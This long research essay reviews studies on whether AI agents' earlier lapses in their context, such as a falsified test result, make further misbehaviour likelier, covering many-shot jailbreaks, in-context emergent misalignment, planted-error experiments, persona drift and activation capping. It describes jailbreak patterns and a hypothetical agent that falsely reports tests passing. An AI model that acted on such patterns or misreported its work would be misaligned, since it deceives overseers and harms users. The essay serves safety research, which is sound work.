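| 1 | 0.25% | 0.2 points |
| 4 | 1.8% | 0.5 points |
| 9 | 12% | 2.0 points |
| 16 | 50% | 5.4 points |
| 25 | 88% | 4.2 points |
| 36 | 98% | 0.9 points |

The loop gain varies along this curve. The first bad example raises the chance of another by 0.2 percentage points, while one added to a dozen others raises it by nearly 6 points.

Suppose an agent followed the curve and its clean steps had no effect. After its first lapse, it would take about 400 steps on average to reach the second. The third would follow about 180 steps later, and the fifth would come about 56 steps after the fourth. This would be a self-conditioning loop that started slowly. But for a Bayesian agent, the hundreds of clean steps after the first lapse would lower the odds of the persona again. Every example that Bigelow and colleagues supplied fitted the persona, so their results don't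 show how much a clean step would count.

Tests of defences give conflicting results on how much good examples help. When Anil and colleagues placed refusals before a dialogue with 205 bad examples, the rate of harmful answers fell only from 61 to 54 per cent, whereas a written warning reduced it to 2 per cent. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead placed one refusal after the final question, which greatly reduced harmful answers in several models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Recent good conduct may therefore have more effect than earlier good conduct, although the two studies used different models and different refusals. If so, an agent that behaves well for a while after a lapse would recover more easily than one would expect from the total number of good and bad steps.

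### Spread to unrelated questions

Anil and colleagues found that examples of one kind of misbehaviour had little effect on other kinds. Examples from a category about discrimination did not produce harmful answers about deception, but a mix of examples from every category except deception produced them about as well as examples of deception itself. This suggests that an agent that has only falsified tests would be likely to pick up a habit of falsifying tests, while one that has misbehaved in many different ways would be at greater risk of general misbehaviour.

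Afonin and colleagues (2026) reported in *Emergent misalignment via in-context learning* that narrow bad examples in the prompt can make a model misbehave on unrelated questions. According to the summary in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Afonin and colleagues attributed the effect to a conflict between safety and following the context, and found that telling the model to prioritise the context strengthened the effect.

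The examples don't have to be harmful. For *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* (2026), Berczi, Kim and colleagues gave models harmless biographical facts about Adolf Hitler, such as his birthplace and taste in music, without naming him. Llama 3.3 70B began to identify itself as Hitler after about six facts, and did so almost every time by 15. On 38 questions about other subjects, its average alignment score fell from about 91 to 74 out of 100. Lists of German cities, Israeli dishes or bird names produced essentially no change of persona, even with 90 examples. Berczi and colleagues suggest that a model changes persona only if the examples fit a coherent character familiar from its training data. A dishonest engineer may be such a character too, but one falsified test is much weaker evidence of who is writing than six facts about one man's life.

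A persona learned this way can also appear only in certain situations. In another experiment, Berczi and colleagues put tags around the facts about Hitler and mixed in untagged answers from an ordinary AI assistant. The model then answered tagged questions as Hitler almost every time, and stayed closer to its normal persona on untagged ones. An agent might likewise be dishonest about tests and honest about everything else.

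It is also unclear how deeply the examples change the model. One reader who tried to reproduce the result found that the model often commented on the profile it was being given, and the experimenters agreed that the effect is largely role-play. This fits the results of *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026), which found that examples in the prompt change what a model says but barely change an internal measure of what it treats as true. Role-play would still be dangerous in an agent that can delete files, but a model playing a part may be easier to return to its normal behaviour.

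### The same harmful answers as demonstrations and as documents

An agent may treat its earlier steps as a pattern to continue or as information about what has happened so far. Liu and colleagues tested how much this difference matters by presenting the same harmful answers in different ways. They drew ten separate sets of eight answers from risky financial advice and ten more from reckless advice about extreme sports. In the demonstration version, each answer followed its question, and the prompt ended with a new question and an empty space for the response. In the document version, the same answers appeared as excerpts to consult. Each prompt ended with one of 64 questions, most of them on unrelated subjects.

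Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misaligned answers to 30.6 per cent of questions after the financial demonstrations and 0.6 per cent after the documents, a gap of 30.0 percentage points. The gap for sports was 31.6 points. For example, when asked about feeling isolated after moving abroad, the model that had read demonstrations advised cutting off all contact with friends and family at home. After reading the same advice as documents, it suggested learning a few phrases of the language and building connections gradually. The gaps stayed at 27 to 30 points when Liu and colleagues kept only the 35 questions furthest from money, danger, health and crime. People who rated a sample of the answers without knowing which version had produced them found similar differences.

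The question-and-answer layout alone did not cause the effect. When a label described the same question-and-answer pairs as negative examples, the rate of misaligned answers was zero. When the prompt presented the answers as a log of an assistant's responses, the rate was 3.9 per cent, and an explicit request to continue in the same way raised it to 52.3 per cent. The same request raised the rate for documents from zero to 68 per cent. Harmful content was also necessary, because a request to continue from safe answers of matching length produced no misaligned answers.

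The most relevant test for agents used real conversation histories. The harmful answers appeared either as the assistant's own earlier turns or as the results of tool calls. The user's final message contained a new question, with or without a request to keep the earlier "response pattern, style, attitude, and decision rule". The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

| Where the harmful answers appeared | Request to continue | Gemini 3.1 Pro, finance | Gemini 3.1 Pro, sports | Grok 4.1, finance | Grok 4.1, sports |
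|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant's own turns | No | 4.8 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Assistant's own turns | Yes | 52.4 | 45.7 | 35.2 | 19.0 |
| Tool results | No | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tool results | Yes | 44.8 | 45.7 | 1.0 | 1.9 |

Without the request, a history of eight harmful answers that seemed to be the model's own had very little effect on its answers to unrelated questions. The request raised Gemini's rate by about 45 points whether the harmful answers came from the assistant or from a tool. xAI's Grok mostly followed the pattern only when it appeared in the assistant's own turns, so at least one model responds differently to its apparent past conduct than to other text.

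These results are weak evidence for a change of persona. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a model simply following an instruction to copy bad answers would produce the same pattern. Instruction-following is harder to invoke for the demonstrations, which contained no explicit request. But they left an empty space after a run of examples, which is a standard way to ask a language model to continue a pattern.

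Three other models, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5, gave no misaligned answers in either version, but Liu and colleagues collected only 32 answers per condition from each, so a true rate as high as 9 per cent could have gone unnoticed. Older open models from the Qwen and Mistral families showed no consistent effect, even with 128 examples in some tests, and mostly refused or became incoherent.

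Contrary to the 2024 power law, more examples did not always strengthen the effect. With financial demonstrations, Gemini's rate was about 40 per cent at two, four and eight examples, then fell to 27 per cent at 16 and 8 per cent at 64, as it refused more often. This result comes from a single set of examples, so their content or the length of the prompt might explain the fall. Alternatively, the model may have learned to refuse after a long series of harmful answers because it looks like an attack. If so, this learned refusal may not protect an agent whose few lapses are scattered among hundreds of normal steps.

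Liu and colleagues also found a way to remove the effect in Gemini. Prompts that asked the model to continue the harmful pattern, some of which claimed a false authority, produced misaligned answers 40 to 56 per cent of the time. When a system message told the model to treat the text as untrusted evidence, the rate fell to zero in all four tests, each with 105 answers. The model could still find information in the text, such as a code that appeared only there. This defence would be harder to use on an agent's own history, because the agent has to continue most of what it was doing. The system message would have to tell it to carry on with the work without taking its past conduct as a guide to what is acceptable.

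### Whether an open task invites an agent to continue

People rarely ask an agent to preserve the attitude of its earlier steps. But like the demonstrations, an agent's context is a record of behaviour that stops where the next action belongs. Liu and colleagues warn that replayed records of an assistant's work can imply a policy when they end this way. Their conversation histories, which had little effect unless the model was asked to preserve the earlier attitude, ended with a new question from the user on a different subject. A new question gives the model a natural point to return to its usual behaviour, and an agent has no such break between one step and the next.

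On the other hand, a task such as making software faster without breaking it does not require the same decision rule at every step. Honest testing is part of the job, so an agent that falsifies a second test is departing from its instructions. In *History Anchors*, Gemini usually continued a harmful history without being instructed to, but Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did not. An unfinished task may therefore be enough to lead some models, but not others, to continue earlier bad behaviour.

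Even when invited to misbehave, models seem more likely to repeat the kind of misbehaviour shown in the prompt than to misbehave in unrelated ways. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues had Gemini retrieve financial documents from a collection that was half harmful, and told it to follow the behaviour in them. It gave unsafe answers to 18.8 per cent of financial questions, but only 4.5 per cent of its coherent answers to the general questions were misaligned. An open task might therefore lead an agent that has falsified one test to falsify another, but not to lie about a deleted file.

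An experimenter could test this by resampling from step 41 with either the falsified record or an honest one, each with and without a short neutral user message before the next step. If the message reduced later falsifications mainly in the runs with the falsified record, the lack of interruption probably made the agent more likely to keep falsifying.

Even if bad examples in the prompt make bad behaviour much more likely, this would not show that an agent's own lapses sustain themselves. In all these experiments, the bad examples are in the prompt before the model writes anything, and its answer is never added to the context for a further test. The resulting curve gives the chance of a bad output after 16 bad examples, but not the chance that an agent would produce 16 lapses by itself. A model that rarely misbehaves may almost never produce enough lapses to reach the steep part of the curve.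 The supplied examples also follow one another directly, while an agent's lapses would be mixed with honest steps and test results.

Because other people or models wrote the examples, the results could overstate or understate the effect of a model's own lapses. A model's own lapses may have more influence, as its own sentences did in the tests by Macar and colleagues. They may also have less, because real lapses may be milder than examples written to be harmful, and the model may have recorded a plausible excuse beside them. Anil and colleagues swapped the user and assistant labels in their dialogues, so that the bad answers seemed to come from the user, and the slope barely changed. This suggests that the models were continuing a pattern in the text rather than drawing a conclusion about their own character.

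## Experiments on models that read their own mistakes

The clearest evidence that a model's earlier output can make its later output worse comes from tasks with right and wrong answers. An experimenter can plant a wrong sum in the model's context without triggering a refusal, and can check every later answer automatically. In many models, errors in the context cause further errors. Models that reason at length before answering resist this effect in some tasks but not in others. The implications for misconduct are less clear, because making an arithmetic mistake isn't dishonest.

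### Repetition and snowballing

*Learning to Break the Loop* (2022), an early example, examined why language models sometimes write the same sentence over and over. The more often a sentence had appeared in the context, the more likely the model was to write it again, and this probability rose fastest for sentences that were likely from the start. The repetition occurred when the program favoured the most likely next words, an extreme case of the sharpening described earlier. This is a self-conditioning loop, but it reinforces only a string of words.

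*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) found a similar effect in reasoning. ChatGPT and GPT-4 often answered questions written for the study wrongly, then defended their answers with at least one false claim. In a separate test, ChatGPT identified 67 per cent of its own mistakes and GPT-4 identified 87 per cent. The models therefore had the knowledge to avoid most of the false claims, and seem to have made them because they had already given a wrong answer.

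### A running sum with planted errors

Sinha and colleagues designed their running-sum task so that neither poor planning nor missing knowledge could cause a failure. The prompt provides the necessary knowledge in a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a value between −99 and 99. The user provides the plan by supplying a word in each turn, and the model must look up its value, add it to the running total and reply with the new total. Five of the seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models in the main test got the first turn right every time, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error.

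Each turn counts as correct if the model adds the right value to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. For example, if the previous total was wrongly −10 and the next word is worth 5, then −5 is correct. An old error therefore isn't counted again on later turns. Accuracy on this measure still fell as the run went on, so the models were making new errors at an increasing rate.

Part of the decline in accuracy came from the length of the context and part from the errors in it. Accuracy at turn 100 was below its initial level even when the history contained no errors, and it fell further as Sinha and colleagues raised the share of planted errors.

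The scoring rule could exaggerate this effect, because a model that noticed an old error and went back to the true total would lose the point. This is unlikely, because the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, and under that restriction they could not reliably add even two values in one turn, let alone recompute a hundred. Copying is also a poor explanation, because each turn usually requires a new total. The errors seem to make the model less accurate in general, which Sinha and colleagues compare to a drift towards a personality that makes errors. A more ordinary explanation may be that a history full of wrong totals gives the model less evidence that its task is to add up the dictionary values.

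Larger models coped better with long runs, but not with errors in their history. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, though their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose. This is consistent with the steeper slopes that Anil and colleagues found in larger models. Larger models may be better at picking up whatever pattern is in their context.

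The planted errors influence the model's later answers, but the loop sustains itself only if that influence is strong enough. For example, if half the answers in a history are wrong, the model must get at least half of its new answers wrong to keep the error rate from falling.

The results changed when Sinha and colleagues switched on the Qwen3 models' thinking mode, in which the models write a long chain of thought before each answer. Accuracy at turn 100 then stayed about the same whatever the share of errors in earlier answers, even when all of them were wrong. The first version of the paper concluded that thinking models do not self-condition, while a later version says more cautiously that thinking mitigates the effect. The paper offers two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results, may weaken its tendency to continue the text in front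 of it. The program also deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model approached each turn afresh.

Asking ordinary models to reason did not protect them from mistakes in their history. When the history contained only final answers, Gemma3 models stopped reasoning despite an explicit instruction to think step by step. When the experimenters also put flawed reasoning into the history, the models' accuracy still suffered. The Gemma3 models were trained differently from the Qwen3 models and also kept their old reasoning in the context, so the comparison can't show which difference matters more. The question is important for agents because systems such as Codex pass old reasoning back to the model. If deleting old reasoning is what protected the Qwen3 models, a thinking agent that keeps it may be less protected.

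Other remedies had mixed results. Telling models to recheck the previous total at every turn helped Gemma3 early on, but the checks soon filled up the context. The same instruction made little difference to Qwen3 in thinking mode. Keeping only the most recent turns in the context helped a great deal, because a running sum depends only on the last total and the next word. An agent that has to make software faster, however, can't discard its first hundred steps so easily.

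Sinha and colleagues also looked for the effect in failed runs from three agent benchmarks, using other researchers' notes on each failure. They estimated that roughly 20 per cent of failures in GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks, resembled self-conditioning, as did 33 per cent in a shopping simulation and 48 per cent in simulated household tasks. One shopping agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. Since nobody edited these runs, the figures show only that agents often repeat their mistakes. An agent that was unable to do the task might produce the same pattern.

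### Wrong attempts at the same problem

Reasoning models do worse on a problem after reading a full but wrong attempt at it. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 such models on eight tasks covering competition mathematics, science questions, code and number puzzles. Each model attempted a problem either from scratch or after reading one or two wrong solutions, which it was told to check first. The wrong solutions came from the three open models that did best on each task, so most models were reading another model's work.

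The open models' accuracy in mathematics typically fell by 10 to 20 percentage points. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 21 fairly hard problems from a 2025 competition, with 16 attempts at each.

| Model | No earlier attempt | One wrong attempt | Two wrong attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.4 | 99.4 | 98.2 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1 | 84.8 | 85.7 |
| Nemotron-32B | 80.4 | 65.5 | 64.6 |
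| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.0 | 48.5 | 49.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.6 | 20.5 | 24.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 49.7 | 36.9 | 41.4 |

Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed, perhaps because the problems were too easy for it. A second wrong attempt made little difference on these problems, but it mattered in the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24. There, Qwen3-32B scored 78 per cent with no earlier attempt, 43 per cent after one and 25 per cent after two.

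Cheng and colleagues also used the puzzle to measure how closely a new answer resembled the old mistake. Any solution can be drawn as a tree showing which numbers are combined first and by what operation. The distance between two solutions is the number of edits needed to turn one tree into the other. After reading a wrong attempt, models produced solutions that were closer to it than those they produced from scratch. The models were partly following the same line of calculation, although they were supposed to be looking for a new one.

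Accuracy still dropped substantially on most tasks when the prompt labelled the attempt as incorrect and warned against copying it. Cheng and colleagues then looked only at cases where the model itself had judged the attempt to be wrong. In these cases, Nemotron models recovered much of their accuracy and sometimes did better than when they started from scratch, but GPT-OSS-20B remained far below its usual level. The Nemotron recovery may be overstated, because models are more likely to spot errors on problems they understand.

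In another test, which came close to a full feedback loop, Cheng and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B solve a problem, read its own solution and try again, repeatedly. Its accuracy gradually declined, whereas a majority vote among independent solutions improved the result. The context held only the latest solution, so growing length is unlikely to explain the decline. This is evidence that a model's own output can amplify its errors, though the researchers chose this model because it was among the most susceptible.

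The drop in a model's accuracy also depends on how many times it sees a mistake. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, showed small open models conversations in which a user asked the same multiple-choice question several times and the assistant kept giving the same wrong answer. One wrong answer reduced accuracy by 10 to 42 per cent, and five reduced it by 24 to 62 per cent. After ten repetitions on a set of hard science questions, at least three quarters of the models' wrong answers matched the planted one. About a third would match by chance, since each question had three wrong options and the experimenters picked one at random. Much of this effect may be copying, so it is weaker evidence than the running-sum experiment for a general tendency to make errors.

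The running sum and the repeated attempts suggest different risks for a thinking agent. In the running sum, each turn is a small new problem that the model can solve without relying on its old reasoning. In the repeated attempts, the model reads a complete but faulty argument about the problem it is still trying to solve. An agent that returns to the same bug for fifty steps, with its earlier theories still in the context, is closer to the second case.

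### Removing a model's own replies

If a model's earlier replies can mislead it, leaving them out should sometimes help. Huang and colleagues found that leaving them out of real conversations often did not reduce the quality of later replies, partly because 36.4 per cent of the later user messages were self-contained requests. Average quality did not fall for GPT-OSS-20B and a small DeepSeek model, but it fell somewhat for GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-4B, mainly on follow-up messages. In a separate test, a user revealed school mathematics problems piece by piece, and models lost accuracy by answering too soon. Removing their earlier replies recovered part of that loss.

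An automated judge found that an earlier reply had caused GPT-5.2 to make a mistake in about 14 per cent of 729 turns. The most common mistake was to keep following an earlier approach after the user had asked for something else. To check that the content of the earlier replies was responsible rather than their length, Huang and colleagues replaced them with unrelated text of equal length in 96 of these cases. The judge found none of the original mistakes in the new answers.

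This result is less decisive than it looks. A model can't carry over a faulty line of code that is no longer in its context, so the change necessarily removes some of the faults. Others might have disappeared even if the experimenters had run the model again with the original replies, because its answers vary from one run to the next. A stronger test would have replaced each faulty reply with a correct one.

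The filler text did lead GPT-5.2 to apologise in one answer that its "earlier replies" had been "unrelated garbage text". The model treated the nonsense in the assistant's position as its own writing. This is only one reply, but it suggests that a model can mistake a prefill for its own work more easily than one might expect.

Agents usually need some record of what they have done, so summarizing earlier replies is more realistic than deleting them. In Huang and colleagues' tests, one-sentence summaries of earlier replies often gave better results than the full replies. Compaction might therefore help an agent escape a bad line of reasoning. It would help the agent that falsified a test at step 40 less if the summary kept the words "tests pass".

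### Correcting a user's error but not one's own

A model that reads its own mistake could also correct it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether models are as good at this as they are at correcting other people. In one version, the user's message contains an error, such as "The answer is 3" after the question of what 1 + 1 makes, and the model replies. In the other, the same words stand at the beginning of the model's own reply, and the model continues from there. The blind spot is

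1 − (accuracy after the model's own error ÷ accuracy after the user's error).

If a model reaches the right answer in 80 per cent of cases after a user's error but in only 20 per cent after its own, the blind spot is 75 per cent. Across 14 models without special training in reasoning, the average blind spot was 64.5 per cent.

The models mostly had the ability to correct themselves but did not use it. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 per cent on average. Tsui attributes the problem to training data. In several common datasets for training chat models, the typical example contains no words such as "wait" or "however" that can mark a correction. In two large datasets written by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot.

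The two versions differ in who made the error and in whether the model is starting a new message (after a user's mistake) or continuing one (after its own). Tsui notes that the design cannot separate these two factors. An agent usually reads a tool result between its mistake and its next step, and that interruption may make a correction more likely.

The 64.5 per cent figure also comes from planted errors, some of them very simple. Tsui separately tested models on errors that models had made themselves and failed to correct. When these errors appeared in a user's message, the models caught between 4.3 and 10.8 per cent of them. This is a minimum for the share they could have caught in their own work, because they may have been able to catch some of the others too, but it is still far below what the headline figure might suggest.

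### Training models to recover

Training seems able to remove much of this weakness. Tsui fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections, which reduced its blind spot by 76 per cent. More than 98 per cent of the examples had nothing to do with mathematics, but the model got better at correcting mathematical errors, so it had apparently learned a general habit of checking.

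Cheng and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B to check an earlier attempt and start from scratch if it was wrong. On problems from one competition, this raised its accuracy after reading a wrong attempt from 17.5 to 40.6 per cent, compared with 51.9 per cent when it had no earlier attempt to read. On the following year's problems, the gain was only about 2 points. The model also became worse at using correct attempts, so an agent with the same training might redo sound work.

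Nam and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models on problems with wrong answers already in the prompt. When the history contained the assistant's mistakes, accuracy was 43 per cent higher on average than after the same kind of training without planted errors. When the mistake came from the user, it was 60 per cent higher. On one test of social reasoning, with three wrong answers in the history, a small Gemma model's accuracy rose from 29 to 69.5 per cent. But the training did little to help models improve over a series of their own attempts. Nam and colleagues explain that a model may learn to ignore a wrong answer and still be unable to find the right one. Its own errors also tend to fall on the problems it finds hardest.

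A model's mistakes also change as it learns, so a fixed collection of errors gradually stops resembling them. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) addresses this for tool-using agents by simulating errors during training, based on the model's current mistakes. If misconduct changes in the same way, training an agent on human-written examples of misbehaviour may prepare it poorly for recovering from its own.

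### From mistakes to misconduct

If a model infers from its context what sort of character is writing, an arithmetic slip suggests someone careless, while a falsified test suggests someone willing to deceive. Inferring a willingness to deceive could affect far more of what the agent does, but the experiments on errors don't measure how strong that inference is.

Developers also train models specifically to avoid dishonest and harmful behaviour, whereas a wrong sum just gets a lower score. Models may therefore break away from a record of misconduct more easily than from a record of mistakes. Results from Liu and colleagues suggest this, since eight harmful answers in a model's apparent history had very little effect on its next answer unless the user asked it to continue in the same manner. However, those answers were on unrelated subjects, while the planted errors mostly concerned the same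 task.

However, the training that protects models against errors may not protect them against misconduct. Reinforcement learning on sums rewards only correct answers, so a model gains nothing by continuing a pattern of wrong ones. But an agent that falsifies a test may earn a reward if the grader doesn't detect it. Misconduct can also be harder to correct. A model can fix a wrong total at once, but an agent that admits to a false test result may have to redo hours of work or report that it has failed.

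Nam and colleagues tested opinions, which fall somewhere between errors and values. They asked GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to answer yes or no to 56 controversial claims, such as that employers should be allowed to monitor their employees. With no earlier answer in the context, the models departed from their usual side less than 5 per cent of the time. They switched to the opposite view in 28 per cent of answers when the conversation showed it as the assistant's earlier reply, and in 18 per cent when the user held it.

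Self-conditioning can therefore affect opinions as well as facts, and an earlier reply that appears to be the model's own can influence its answer more than the user's view does. But either answer to an opinion question is usually acceptable, and sticking to an earlier answer is normal in a conversation. The result is much weaker evidence about whether a model would repeat an act that its training discourages.

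An experimenter could adapt the running-sum design to answer that question. Every history would have the same length and the same number of failed tests, but the experimenter would vary how many of those failures the agent had knowingly recorded as passes. In a second set of histories, the agent would have made the same false records because a faulty tool misreported the results. If the agent then falsified more test results only after the deliberate false records, the cause would be its apparent dishonesty rather than the errors themselves.

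## Measurements of persona drift in long conversations

A model can repeat a wrong answer or stick to an earlier opinion without changing character. Studies of persona drift come closer to measuring a change in character. They show that models drift in long conversations, sometimes into harmful behaviour. Most of the evidence suggests that the other party's messages are the main cause, although in a few cases the model's own replies clearly affect what follows.

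### Instructions that fade

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, had two copies of the same chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds, one playing the user and the other the agent under test. Each had its own system prompt, such as an instruction to reply in French or to sound joyful. The researchers then went back to each round, replaced the user's message with a fixed question and used a short program to score the agent's answer, for example by estimating how likely it was to be in French.

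In 200 conversations between two copies of Llama 2 70B, the model followed its own instruction less and less as the conversation went on. It also began to follow the other copy's instruction, which it could only have picked up from that copy's messages.

Li and colleagues suspected that the model was attending less to its system prompt as the conversation went on. When a language model produces a token, its attention mechanism gives each earlier token a weight, and the weights sum to 1. In a smaller Llama 2 model, the system prompt's share of the weight fell sharply from one turn to the next but stayed almost level within each of the model's replies. If only the length of the context mattered, the share would have kept falling during the replies too. Li and colleagues explain the difference with a simplified mathematical model. In it, the text a language model generates stays close to its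 starting text in the language model's internal space, while another party's text adds new directions that compete for attention.

If this is right, an agent's own steps would do little to weaken the effect of its instructions, and the tool results between them would weaken it more. But the published measurements come from one attention head (one of many components that assign these weights) over 12 conversations, and Li and colleagues call the link to drift a hypothesis. They tested it by raising the system prompt's share of attention from π to π^k, with k between 0 and 1. At k = 0.5, a share of 4 per cent becomes 20 per cent. The model then followed its instructions better, though extra attention to them might have helped even if something else had caused the drift.

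### A direction for the Assistant persona

The method of Li and colleagues needs an explicit instruction to check against. Lu and colleagues measured drift from a model's default persona using activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes each token. The activations at one layer form a long list, or vector, and they searched for a direction in the space of these vectors that separates the Assistant persona from other characters. They did this for the open models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

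They started with 275 roles, ranging from editor to ghost, and wrote five system prompts for each. The model answered 240 questions under every prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role. After an AI judge had removed the answers that didn't express the role, the experimenters averaged the activations over all the tokens in the remaining ones. They also averaged the activations from the model's ordinary answers to the same questions. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the two kinds of average:

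v = (average for the ordinary Assistant) − (average across the fully played roles).

The position of a new reply is the dot product ⟨h, v⟩, where h is the average of the reply's activations. A high value means the model's internal state resembles its state when it acts as the Assistant.

Lu and colleagues checked whether the Assistant Axis was meaningful, since subtracting any two averages gives some direction. They separately found the direction along which the role vectors varied most. It ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to reviewers and consultants, was nearly the same in all three models and closely matched the Assistant Axis. The ordinary Assistant sat almost at one extreme. Pushing activations away from the Assistant end made the models more willing to give themselves human names and life stories, while pushing activations towards it made the models resist jailbreaks that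 assign a harmful persona.

### Which conversations drift

Lu and colleagues then had three other models (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5) play users in four kinds of conversation: coding help, writing help, therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion of AI. For each kind, they ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. The models under test had no system prompt.

The models drifted only slightly in coding and writing conversations, staying within the normal range for the Assistant, but moved far from that range in therapy-like and philosophical conversations. This held for all three models, whichever model played the user. Requests to write in a particular voice also moved a model away from the Assistant persona.

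These results are encouraging for the agent that falsifies a test at step 40, because its work is coding. But helping a user with code for 15 turns is very different from spending 400 steps trying to meet a target that may be impossible. The axis also measures resemblance to the Assistant rather than honesty, so an agent that reports a false test result in a calm, professional tone might barely move along it.

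Lu and colleagues tested whether distance from the Assistant persona predicts harm, using two-turn conversations. In the first turn, the model played one of the 275 roles and answered a harmless question. In the second, it received a harmful request, such as how to carry out a ransomware attack. They combined 2,750 different first turns with 440 harmful requests. The first reply's distance from the Assistant persona correlated with the rate of harmful second replies at r = 0.39 to 0.52, accounting for roughly 15 to 27 per cent of the variation. Models near the Assistant persona very rarely gave harmful answers, while those far from it did so in some roles but not others. For example, the demon role complied more often than the angel role, although both are about equally far from the Assistant.

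The role prompt stayed in the context for both turns, so it could have caused both the unusual first reply and the harmful second one. The correlation is good evidence that position can serve as a warning sign, but it only weakly supports the claim that the first reply caused the second.

None of the three models was at the frontier, and none used a reasoning mode. Outsiders can't measure activations in current closed models, but developers publish some tests of behaviour over several turns. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), Anthropic reports results on conversations about suicide and self-harm. Given a single risky message, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview all gave harmless replies more than 99 per cent of the time. In longer conversations, Opus 4.6 responded appropriately in 64 per cent of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 76 per cent and Mythos Preview in 94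 per cent, with margins of error of 7 to 14 points.

This gap could arise without any drift. A conversation passes only if the model responds appropriately throughout, so longer conversations fail more often even if slips are independent, as in the baseline that Sinha and colleagues calculated for long tasks. If a conversation had ten replies and each was appropriate 95.6 per cent of the time, 64 per cent of conversations would pass. The longer tests may also contain harder situations. Anthropic also reports some regressions on the same subject in the later Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which it largely dealt with by changing the system prompt of its chat service.

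### Does the drift feed on itself?

Lu and colleagues also tested what determines a model's position from one turn to the next. They converted each user message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and used it to predict the position of the model's reply to it. The embeddings explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variance in position, but only about 10 per cent of the variance in how far the model had moved since its previous reply.

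This counts against a simple self-conditioning loop. Compare two extreme possibilities:

position now = effect of the latest message + noise

position now = previous position + effect of the latest message + noise.

Under the second equation, drift accumulates because each message moves the model from its current position. The message should therefore predict the change in position better than the position itself. Lu and colleagues found the reverse, which fits the first equation much better.

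But their result is also consistent with some carry-over. Suppose messages explain 65 per cent of the variation in position, none of the previous position carries over, and the effects of consecutive messages have a correlation of 0.55. The latest message would then explain about 10 per cent of the change, as observed. Both percentages would be the same if 30 per cent of the previous position carried over and the correlation were about 0.67. Distinguishing these cases would require predicting each position from the latest message and the previous position together.

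A more serious objection, which Lu and colleagues acknowledge, is that the user's message depends on what the model has said. In one of their case studies, Qwen promised a distressed user that it would be with them forever. A reply like that could lead the user to write something more intimate, which would move the model further from the Assistant persona. The latest message would predict the model's position very well, even though the model's own reply had prompted that message. A lapse could still grow in this way, but only if the user followed the model's lead.

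Lu and colleagues replayed such conversations with the user's messages unchanged, while editing the model's activations to keep it near the Assistant persona. The edited model gave quite different replies, yet they found that the old user messages did not dramatically disrupt the conversation. This is some evidence that the users' messages mostly did not depend on the model's replies, but it rests on a handful of chosen conversations and an informal judgement of whether they still made sense.

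In another case study, Qwen recovered from a harmful persona. The user told it to act as a broker of inside information, and it answered several unethical requests. The user then asked ordinary questions, such as how a hobby trader should do research. As Qwen answered them, its position returned to the Assistant range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the reruns. The persona had not become entrenched, although a refusal rate of only half suggests that the earlier conversation still had some influence.

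One way to rule out a loop through the user is to fix all the questions in advance. Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, did this with questions from existing datasets and recorded whether the model showed a given behaviour at each turn. They tested refusals, wrong factual answers and sycophancy, which means agreeing with the user too readily. Their measure of persistence is

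T = P(behaviour now | behaviour last turn) + P(no behaviour now | no behaviour last turn).

If the previous turn makes no difference, T is 1. Across three open models, the average was 1.31, which means a behaviour was 31 percentage points more likely after a turn that showed it than after one that didn't. Refusals persisted most. On one set of harmful requests, the models refused 90 per cent of the time after a refusal and 33 per cent after an answer. Wrong answers to trivia questions were only 12 points more likely after another wrong answer than after a correct one. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 showed largely similar patterns.

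Simhi and colleagues arranged the questions so that neighbouring ones were alike. A model that refuses one request about weapons will probably refuse a similar one, whether or not the first is in its context. When the researchers shuffled the questions, the carry-over from one answer to the next shrank. They conclude that history matters more in a coherent conversation, but the similarity of neighbouring questions alone would produce the same result.

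Even if all of the persistence came from the model's own answers, it would fade quickly. If each turn depends only on the one before, a difference of 31 points shrinks to about 3 points (0.31³) after three turns. That could produce short runs of bad answers, but it is far too weak to keep an agent misaligned for 360 steps.

### Capping the drift

The method Lu and colleagues used to hold a model near the Assistant persona is called activation capping. At selected layers, it replaces the activation vector h for each token with

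h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest position allowed. Suppose τ is 5. If a token's position is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If its position is 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2v and brings the position up to 5. The method leaves a model alone as long as it stays close enough to the Assistant persona.

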